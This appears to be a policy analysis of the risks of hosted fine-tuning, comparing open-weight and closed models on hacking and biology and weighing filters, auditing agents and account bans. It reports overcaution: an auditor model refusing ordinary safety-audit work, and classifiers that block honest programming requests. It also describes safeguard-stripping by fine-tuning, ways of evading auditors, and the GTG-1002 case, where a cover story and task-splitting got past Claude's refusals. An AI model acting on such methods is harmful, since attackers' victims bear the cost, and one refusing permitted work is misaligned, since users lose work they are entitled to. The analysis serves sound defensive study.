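One success in ten may be enough for a patient attacker. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with the best closed models. Running costs are not a major barrier. AISI estimated that a full attempt on this network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Against a real company, the first failed attempt could end the attack,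 in which case a model that succeeds on its first attempt is much more useful.

Retrying also doesn't help when the model can't do a task at all, and tests on 41 flaws suggest that Kimi K3 couldn't produce finished browser exploits. The two agencies called their assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

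### GLM-5.3 and why the figures differ

Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3, released in August, can produce complete exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it did so in 50 of 410 attempts when Anthropic ran ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. On a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never succeeded. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if people see open ones as dangerous, though these results also make its own lead look short.

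AISI dates Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability to April 2026, so by this comparison GLM-5.3 was about 4 months behind. But GLM-5.3 hadn't caught up with the best closed models. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's table, and the top American models averaged 76% in the joint test of Kimi K3 later the same month.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a hacking version of Epoch's index and gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. In 13 scenarios, a model had to choose its own route through a simulated network and recover when an approach failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed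 models, starting with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3.

In a test from late November, however, two open-weight models matched or beat all five closed models. The security company A Security built new web applications with 14 planted flaws each and ran its own hacking system on them with different models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run, and the other four closed models did worse. The difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw in 14. The test included no Anthropic model, and A Security's system did some of the planning, which probably helps weaker models most.

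Estimates of the lag differ mostly because they are based on different tasks. Open-weight models match the tested closed models at finding flaws in small web applications when someone else has built the system around the model. They trail by about 4 months on short tasks and about 7 months on long attacks that a model has to run alone. The estimates also depend on which closed models are used for comparison, since Mythos Preview is easier to match than its replacement. The starting date matters too, because counting back from October instead of August adds two months to GLM-5.3's lag without any change in the model.

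Whether open-weight models can complete an attack is a better measure of the risk from hosted tuning than any of these lags. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases, before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who needs only such exploits can already use an open-weight model. A closed model that could produce them more reliably or cheaply would add some risk, but much less than one that made the attack possible for the first time.

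### Biology

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. But CAISI graded whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were accurate. A model that readily gave detailed but wrong instructions would look dangerous on this test, so the result is evidence that GLM-5.2 refuses less often, not that it is more capable.

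Science benchmarks come closer to measuring ability. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on FrontierScience, compared with 79% to 83% for the closed models, and it scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond. Both benchmarks include biology, but they consist of exam problems with short answers. Someone trying to grow a pathogen would need help with failed experiments, and a multiple-choice score is a poor measure of how well a model can give it.

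OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss is more relevant, and it still left the model short of o3. But that work dates from August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 now scores 11 ECI points above the larger gpt-oss model. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so the lag of 4 to 7 months can't be used to estimate the added risk of biological misuse. That estimate requires tests that grade whether the model's help would work.

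### Reasons the gap may be larger or smaller than it looks

Developers may have trained on the benchmarks, or on questions much like them. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers put more effort into the public ones. CAISI's results on its two programming tests fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 36 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. PortBench may also be harder, which could explain some of the difference. But Z.ai placed its model, GLM-5.2, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test.

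Irregular found direct signs of memorisation when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. Sometimes the reconstructed code only supported what the model had already found, and Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too. A Security's result is harder to explain by contamination, because the company built its web applications for the test. To limit contamination, Artificial Analysis has rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that developers can't train on most of it, PYMNTS reports.

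Closed developers also keep some models private. Epoch can't score a model without enough public results, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. That would make the lag behind the true frontier longer than the published figure. This difference matters little for hosted tuning, since customers can't tune a model the developer hasn't released to them.

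Other errors make open-weight models look weaker than they are. Getting the best out of a model takes work, which evaluators call elicitation. AISI says it made no special effort to do this with the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI did use a prompt that Z.ai had written for mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A determined attacker could spend weeks on such adjustments.

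Mistakes in hosting an open-weight model can also lower its scores. They can make its answers worse without causing an obvious failure, so an evaluator who doesn't check for them may report a hosting fault as a gap in ability. CAISI guarded against this by running GLM-5.2 itself and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. A Security had to keep DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on one hosting provider after trouble with runs through another.

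Contamination is probably the larger problem for general scores, because many of the benchmarks are public and Epoch's researchers expect their figure to understate the gap. The balance is less clear for hacking. AISI's figure may slightly overstate the lag for an attacker who puts effort into elicitation, but it may understate the lag for attacks on systems with active defenders, where a weaker model has fewer chances to recover from a mistake.

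### The closed models that customers can tune

The lead of closed frontier models adds to the risk of hosted tuning only if customers can tune those models. Epoch's May 2026 index uses one scale to rate open-weight models and the main closed models that OpenAI's and Microsoft's customers can tune. The last column gives Epoch's range of uncertainty.

| Model | Kind | Released | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
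| GPT-4.1 | Closed, tunable | April 2025 | 137.6 | 135.1–142.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | August 2025 | 140.8 | 135.3–148.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | Open-weight | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| o4-mini | Closed, tunable | April 2025 | 146.9 | 143.7–153.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| GPT-5 | Closed, tunable with approval | August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
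| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed, no self-serve tuning | April 2026 | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |

GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model even at release. OpenAI's o1 had scored 5 points higher four months earlier. DeepSeek's updated R1 overtook GPT-4.1 about six weeks after its release, and by April 2026 Kimi K2.6 was 14 points ahead, as much as the best score rises in a year. In the October 2025 edition of the index, GPT-4.1 mini scored 134.6, compared with 136.2 for GPT-4.1.

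GPT-5 is the most capable closed model that Microsoft is known to let customers tune. In April it was roughly level with Kimi K2.6, and open-weight models have improved since. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which scores 153.7 on Epoch's index, and by Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with a closed model from September 2026. So an attacker who can run the largest open-weight models probably has a stronger model to start from than either company's tuning service offers.

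Google and Amazon could be exceptions, because it is unclear which versions of Gemini and Claude their customers can tune. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 146.7, well below Kimi K2.6, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 156.6, about 5 points above Kimi K2.6. If customers could tune Gemini 3.1 Pro, they would have had a higher-scoring model than any open-weight model available in April.

An attacker with one gaming card can't run Kimi K2.6, but may no longer have much reason to use GPT-4.1. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best AI models within a year, and GPT-4.1 is now 20 months old. In the May index, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch lists as having 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9, 7 points more than GPT-4.1. At 4 bits per parameter, weights of that size take up about 17.5 gigabytes and fit on a high-end gaming card. Tuning a model needs more memory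 than running it, so the attacker might have to use a smaller model or rent a machine for a few hours.

The gap between the best closed and open-weight models would matter again if a company let customers fine-tune its best model. In April 2026, that would have meant OpenAI offering GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 8 points above the best open-weight model, instead of GPT-4.1, which scored 14 points below it.

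## What does fine-tuning give an attacker on each kind of model?

Fine-tuning can help an attacker by stopping a model from refusing harmful requests or by making it more skilled at a harmful task. Removing refusals is cheap and works on both open-weight and closed models. Adding skill takes more money and expertise, and the gains are less certain.

Fine-tuning can raise the chance that a model cooperates with an attacker, or the chance that the attacker then succeeds. An invented example shows why it helps to separate these effects. Suppose a closed model cooperates 20% of the time, and the attacker succeeds in 15% of the cases where it does. The attacker's overall chance of success is 20% × 15%, or 3%. Tuning that removes every refusal raises this to 15%. Tuning that only raises the success rate after cooperation, from 15% to 18%, brings the overall chance to 3.6%.

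Fine-tuning away refusals gives an attacker nothing if the model already cooperates. Kimi K3 attempted exploit development when American and British testers asked it to, so someone who wants to hack with it needs a more skilful model rather than fewer refusals. An attacker gains much more from tuning a capable closed model that usually refuses, provided nothing else stops them.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

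OpenAI measured both effects in its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. A lack of expertise would explain that limit better than a lack of money, because training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At $4 an hour, that is $8.4 million, also a seven-figure sum.

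Wallace and colleagues first trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability on general benchmarks such as GPQA. They also built one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. The table compares these two versions with o3 and the open-weight models of the time. For OpenAI's own biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 trained not to refuse.

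| Test | What it measures | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how in biology, by multiple choice | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking |
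| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests by SecureBio | Work with pathogens and molecular biology | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Finding and exploiting flaws | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Carrying out a whole attack | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

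The largest gain came from removing refusals. The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused every question, while the tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Much of this knowledge was already in the model before tuning. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing.

The tuned model improved less at laboratory troubleshooting. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though OpenAI had aimed part of the training at that weakness. Troubleshooting matters more for biological weapons than the written answers do, because an attacker can look up many facts but may not know why an experiment has failed.

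On the four automated tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. SecureBio also tried the model on longer design tasks and had people probe it by hand. OpenAI reports that SecureBio judged the model less reliable overall and less thorough than o3.

Specialist training barely helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The training raised the model's score on professional hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error. The researchers tried several other ways to improve its performance, but none added more than four percentage points.

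Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general skills of this kind, so further practice on hacking puzzles fixed little. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-funded group could afford that when searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, but that the risk of discovery would probably deter someone attacking a live system.

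These results suggest that an attacker gains more from a better base model than from specialist tuning of a weaker one. But they date from 2025, when even o3 could not get through a simple simulated network without hints. GLM-5.3 now produces complete browser exploits in some attempts, and reinforcement tuning can reward those successes, so specialist tuning might improve it more than it improved gpt-oss.

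### What the gpt-oss comparison left out

Wallace and colleagues did not tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with those models.

OpenAI erred on the side of caution when it compared a tuned gpt-oss with an untuned Kimi K2 to decide whether to release gpt-oss. If the tuned gpt-oss is only slightly better than the untuned Kimi K2, it may be no better than a tuned Kimi K2, in which case the release adds even less risk than OpenAI reported. For a decision about hosted tuning, comparing a tuned closed model with untuned open models exaggerates the closed model's advantage. The hacking tests are even less useful for that decision because o3 was the only other model in them.

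In the study, OpenAI also removed the refusals from o4-mini, using the same mixture of training data as for gpt-oss, and the two models then scored about the same on biology. o4-mini was the strongest model that OpenAI's self-serve customers could ever tune. An attacker who could run gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 would therefore have gained little biological knowledge by tuning o4-mini instead, even if the job had passed OpenAI's screening.

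OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its method. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations and says that OpenAI reported adopting 9. METR's table lists only 8 as adopted. The ninth may be a recommendation about risk thresholds that METR classed as only partly addressed. OpenAI received 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers, including METR, and acted on 11.

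METR rated six of its recommendations as urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five and part of the sixth. That is a fairly good record for a review with a narrow scope. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could implement within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

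METR's remaining complaint is about OpenAI's claim that the tuned gpt-oss stayed below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore compare the tuned model with o3, but they can't check how far it was from "High".

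METR also points out that the study did not cover attackers who start from a model someone else has fine-tuned. A biology company with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker could heavily retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the weights. An attacker could then start from that model without paying for the specialist training.

### What it costs to tune an open-weight model

Removing refusals from an open-weight model costs almost nothing. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which a few hundred training steps (each one update to the weights) undid the usual safeguards with negligible compute.

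Most attackers don't need to tune away an open-weight model's safeguards themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have already tuned to disable safeguards. Hadley, who studied terrorist misuse, found almost no guardrails left on models with their refusals removed, which are usually called "abliterated" models.

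The cost of specialist tuning depends much more on the model's size. gpt-oss-120b fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K3 needs 18 such chips to hold its 1.4 terabytes of weights. Data-centre servers commonly contain eight chips, so an attacker would probably rent three servers. That leaves about 500 gigabytes of memory for training a LoRA add-on.

Three servers cost $96 an hour, or about $2,300 a day, at the rate of $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues use for an H100. An individual could afford that. Getting a model with 2.8 trillion parameters to train properly across three servers is harder, and every failed run adds to the cost.

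Changing all the weights instead of training an add-on takes far more hardware. A common method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. For Kimi K3 that is 45 terabytes, which requires 560 chips and costs about $54,000 a day. OpenAI's imagined attacker could pay for several weeks of this, but a lone attacker could not.

| Model | Chips to hold the weights | Rent per day at $4 per chip-hour |
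|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | $96 |
| Kimi K3, with an add-on | 18, so probably 24 in practice | About $2,300 |
| Kimi K3, changing every weight | 560 | About $54,000 |

The figure for gpt-oss-120b is for running the model, and tuning it takes somewhat more memory. A small group can still afford to tune a model of that size many times, but with Kimi K3 it can afford few failed attempts.

### What tuning does to a closed model

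Hosted tuning removes the hardware problem. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The tuned model then answered a wide range of harmful requests that the examples had not covered, including requests for malware. Tuning removed the refusals of Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat just as easily.

In the Stanford HAI policy paper *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), Qi and several of his co-authors concluded that tuning had uncovered harmful behaviour the model was already capable of, rather than teaching it new behaviour. They also found that training on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened refusals, though by less, so an honest customer can make a model less safe without meaning to.

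Later studies again got harmful behaviour out of closed models through their providers' tuning services.

The Stanford HAI brief claims that closed models are nearly as risky as open ones if users can fine-tune them. This is right about model-level safeguards, since fine-tuning on a few examples removed the refusals of both an open-weight and a closed model. But risk also depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. GPT-3.5 Turbo had only modest ability, even without refusals. A frontier model without refusals would be more dangerous than a weaker open-weight model if the attacker could use it freely.

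An attacker who fine-tunes a closed model still can't use it freely, because tuning changes only the customer's version of the weights and leaves the provider's system-level safeguards in place. Each request still goes through the provider's servers, where one filter can check the request and another can check the answer before the customer receives it. How close tunable closed models come to open ones therefore depends on how well these safeguards work when the model itself no longer refuses harmful requests.

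### Estimating the worst a tuned closed model could do

A provider deciding whether to let customers fine-tune a frontier model needs to know what a malicious customer could get out of it. The best available estimate usually comes from testing the model with its safeguards off. For example, Wallace and colleagues treated the results from o3 without refusals as an upper bound on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3.

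The same reasoning applies fairly well to tuning. Most of what tuning achieved on gpt-oss came from removing refusals, and a test on a model trained not to refuse already includes that gain. If the testers also give the model web browsing and other tools, the test includes most of what made gpt-oss better at biology. The remaining gain came from specialist training and was small for hacking. A customer would also struggle to match OpenAI's researchers, who had full control of the training and no screening to get past.

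A model's score depends on how the testers turned off its safeguards. If they disabled only the filters, the model may still refuse some tasks because of its training and score lower than a tuned version would. A version trained not to refuse gives a better estimate, though the difference is small for models that rarely refuse the test in question. o3 refused only 0.7% of OpenAI's hacking tasks, so the researchers used the ordinary version for those.

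A safeguards-off score can still understate what a model could achieve. Specialist training could add more to a newer model than it added to gpt-oss, and better tools can raise any model's score. OpenAI describes its hacking results as probable lower bounds for that reason. An analyst can use the score as a rough value for s_c, the closed model's chance of success when nobody interferes, and account for the provider's filters separately.

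### Could open-weight models resist tuning?

If an open-weight model kept its safeguards when fine-tuned, it would be a weaker substitute for a tuned closed model. Restricting hosted tuning would then prevent more harm, because attackers whom a provider turned away would have a less useful alternative. To make safeguards withstand tuning, researchers have mainly tried training the finished model to resist tampering or keeping dangerous material out of its training data from the start.

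*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported a training method whose safeguards survived tuning attacks of hundreds of steps, in tests against 26 attacks. Earlier safeguards had failed after a handful of steps. But in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite two later studies in which the method struggled to resist tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They left it out of their own comparison for those reasons and because it was expensive and delicate to run.

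Even if the method had worked as first reported, hundreds of steps would not have been much of an obstacle, because OpenAI's assumed attacker could pay for far more.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing dangerous biology from a model's training data would make the model harder to turn to harmful use. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on data without documents about dual-use biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Their two-stage filter, which sent only suspicious documents to a classifier, used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

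They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model did not see the options together. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions and about as well on everything else.

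The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could resist. Tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, whereas it quickly weakened the safeguards added after training.

That is a large improvement over earlier methods, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering would still cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to tune a model.

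Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the attacker supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. The researchers point out that an attacker who can find the passage could read it without the model, so this may give the attacker little extra help. Circuit-breaking, a separate technique that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, did stop the models from using such passages. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both tuned a model and gave it the passage.

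#### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins instead of in text, with and without viral proteins in the data. The models had up to 3 billion parameters. When viral proteins were filtered out, the larger models lost more performance on viruses than the smaller ones did, but performed about the same on other proteins.

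The cost of undoing the filtering also rose with model size. A model with 650 million parameters needed less than 4 hours on one H100 to fully recover its performance at predicting missing parts of viral proteins. The model with 3 billion parameters needed 12 to 20 hours, or $47 to $79. These figures leave out the cost of finding the data, which is low because most viral protein sequences are public. The researchers trained each model only once and measured general performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

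Two results allow a very rough estimate of the cost of undoing a good filter on a large language model. The protein models recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the 315 billion in their original training. The attack on the models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% of their original training data. If undoing a good filter on gpt-oss-120b took the same shares of the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train it, it would cost between $5,000 and $37,000. The true figure could lie well outside that range, since the models differ greatly in size and design. A sum of that order would deter some individuals but would be little obstacle to a well-funded group.

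Filtering has worked less well in real products than in these experiments. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount it took from several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues nevertheless found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, which means the filter had not removed much ability. They suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training the model on the missing material.

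*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that the results of filtering training data depend on how developers do it. Removing a whole field of science or engineering appears to hold up better under fine-tuning than removing a narrow topic or trying to prevent toxic language. Hacking is particularly hard to filter out because a model learns to attack software from much of the same material that teaches it to write and defend software. A developer who removed that material would probably lose customers who want help with programming.

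#### What resistance would change

Suppose filtering did work, and cut a well-equipped attacker's chance of success with an open-weight model from 10% to 4%, the level assumed earlier for an attacker who can run only a small model. By the same arithmetic, hosted tuning would then add 5.5 successes per 100 attackers who can switch models after being stopped, up from 2.5. Total harm would fall because open-weight models would be less useful to attackers, but a larger share of the remaining harm would come through the hosted service.

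This could take years. Filtering a future model does nothing about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, whose weights people have already downloaded. An attacker needs only one capable open-weight model that lacks the protection, so every leading open-weight developer would have to filter, and the older models would have to become too weak to matter. For hacking, where filtering is least practical, that may never happen.

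Developers of closed models could benefit sooner from filtering dangerous biology out of training data. To restore the missing knowledge through a hosted service, a customer might have to upload hundreds of millions of tokens on the subject, whereas 10 examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The provider would then have far more data in which to notice the attempt.

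## What are monitoring and revocation worth?

A company that hosts fine-tuning runs the machines, so it can check a customer's job at every stage. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) lists the usual checks as content filters on the training data, tests of the tuned model and moderation of live requests. The provider can also ask who the customer is before any of these checks, and ban the account or switch the model off afterwards. It loses most of these controls once someone else has the weights.

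| Stage of the job | What the provider can do | What is left once someone has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Check identity and payment | Nothing, unless the user rents machines from a company that keeps records |
| Uploading training data | Screen the examples | Nobody else sees the data |
| Finishing the tuning | Test the tuned model and hold it back | Only the user can test it |
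| Using the tuned model | Run classifiers on requests and answers | The user can leave filters off |
| Discovering misuse | Ban the account, warn victims, tell the police | There is no account to ban, though police can still investigate the crime itself |
| Withdrawing a model | Switch off one tuned model, or the base model for everyone | Existing copies keep working |

*Surgery* (2026) notes that the provider of a hosted service is fully responsible for safety and may be legally liable for harmful outputs. This gives the provider a reason to pay for monitoring and revocation. How much these measures reduce risk depends on how often they catch attackers and whether they catch them before they do harm.

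### Catching a harmful job before anyone uses it

Harmful training data can look harmless to a filter that reads one example at a time. Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's service to tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with eight published attacks, and all eight got past OpenAI's checks. They had chosen attacks that would pass, so the result doesn't show how well the checks work against cruder attempts.

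They then had an AI agent audit each job. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, and run a standard set of 330 harmful requests, adapting them to what it found in the data. It then rated the job's risk from 0 to 10. They built the agent on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on the more capable Opus 4 made it refuse some of the work.

The agent audited the eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones 20 times each. One of the harmless jobs taught a model Kashmiri. The table gives the share of audits of harmful jobs that raised an alarm, at two levels of tolerance for false alarms.

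| What the auditor used | Caught with no false alarms | Caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits with data and questions, reviewed by another agent | 49.4% | 50.7% |

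The headline detection rate of 56.2% depends on accepting one false alarm in 100 harmless audits. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, the same tools' detection rate drops to 6.2%. The result in the last row looks more useful to a provider, because pooling ten audits caught about half of the harmful jobs without a false alarm. But that test used only five harmless jobs, which can't represent the variety of real customers' work.

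False alarms matter because most customers are honest. Suppose a provider audits 100,000 honest jobs and 100 harmful ones. At the headline rates, it catches 56 of the harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1,000 honest ones, so only about 1 in 19 flagged jobs is harmful. OpenAI's customers tuned hundreds of thousands of models, so a large provider could easily have to review that many flagged jobs.

Some of the false alarms involved customers who meant no harm but whose models had become less safe. The model tuned on Kashmiri occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently, and ordinary tuning is known to weaken refusals. A provider could reasonably hold such a model back without treating the customer as an attacker.

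The 56.2% is also an average over eight kinds of attack. The agent caught every kind at least sometimes, but an attacker who knew about the audit would choose the kind it misses most. Egler and colleagues accept that attackers "can still frequently evade the detector". On the other hand, the agent ran on a 2025 model and usually worked for only about 20 turns, and the 56.2% excludes anything the provider might notice later. If live monitoring caught half of the attackers the audit missed, the two together would catch 78%.

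Newer methods inspect the tuned model itself, which a provider can do because it holds the weights. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA add-on that makes a tuned model describe what its tuning taught it. They tuned hundreds of copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have known habits, such as playing down fire risks, and trained a single add-on across these copies to report the habits. A provider would have to train such an add-on for each base model, but could then apply it to every customer's tuned version of that model.

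They tried the add-on on nine models they had covertly tuned to comply with harmful requests. Another program used each model's answers to make five guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs, and the method identified seven of the nine models in at least one of five runs. This standard is easier than Egler and colleagues', because their agent also had to tell harmful jobs from harmless ones.

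The add-on can also report problems that don't exist. In a separate test, Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models trained to hide their abilities, and it reported such hiding in 33% of their answers. It also did so in 15.8% of answers from models that concealed other bad behaviour but weren't hiding their abilities.

*CANARY* (2026) presents a method for finding traces of harmful tuning in a model's internal activity. The method detected no signal distinguishable from normal after tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random text. A test of the model's written answers detected harmful medical advice only when it made up at least 7.5% of the training data. A provider that tests only written answers could therefore miss smaller amounts.

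*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) gives a better idea of how often false alarms occur, because it covers 48 models, each tuned on a different harmless task. The method wrongly flagged one or two of the 48 in each of three runs, or 2% to 4%. Three of the four false alarms came from one model that had picked up the word "record" from its training task and used it in nearly every reply. The method looks for a different problem, poisoned data that an outsider has slipped into a training set, but providers that monitor fine-tuning face the same difficulty. Customers pay to change a model, and the provider has to tell the changes they want from the ones it should worry about.

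### Live traffic and dual-use work

A tuned model that passes the audit still runs on the provider's servers, where the provider can screen requests and answers with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block whatever looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company set these classifiers to handle hacking requests to Claude Fable 5, its most capable general-release model at the time. They block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to find security flaws, and many that are probably innocent.

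Anthropic deliberately chose this wide margin. Someone who tricks the classifiers slightly may then get only an answer that was harmless anyway. But the model also refuses ordinary programming work from honest users, which especially affects people who defend software for a living.

The same problem affects tuning, since a security company's file of example exploits may look much like a criminal's. A provider can refuse both, or find out who the customer is and what they intend to do.

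### The GTG-1002 espionage case

Providers do catch some people misusing their ordinary services. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators had found them. Anthropic says it banned other accounts in that period and chose these because it knew enough about them to study the attackers' techniques. The count doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many attackers Anthropic missed.

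Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

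The operators didn't tune Claude. They told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. This worked for long enough to launch the campaign. The sustained activity eventually gave the group away. At its peak, it reached thousands of requests, several a second. With a model tuned never to refuse, the group would not have needed the cover story, but the provider could still have seen that volume of traffic.

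Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025 but does not say when it began, so it is unknown how long the group had been active before detection. It then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and affected organisations.

Ten days is a long time compared with the pace of the attack. In one example from Anthropic's account, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, write an exploit and get in, with a few minutes of human review. In another, it took two to six hours to extract and sort a database. So the bans probably protected mainly the organisations that the group had not yet reached.

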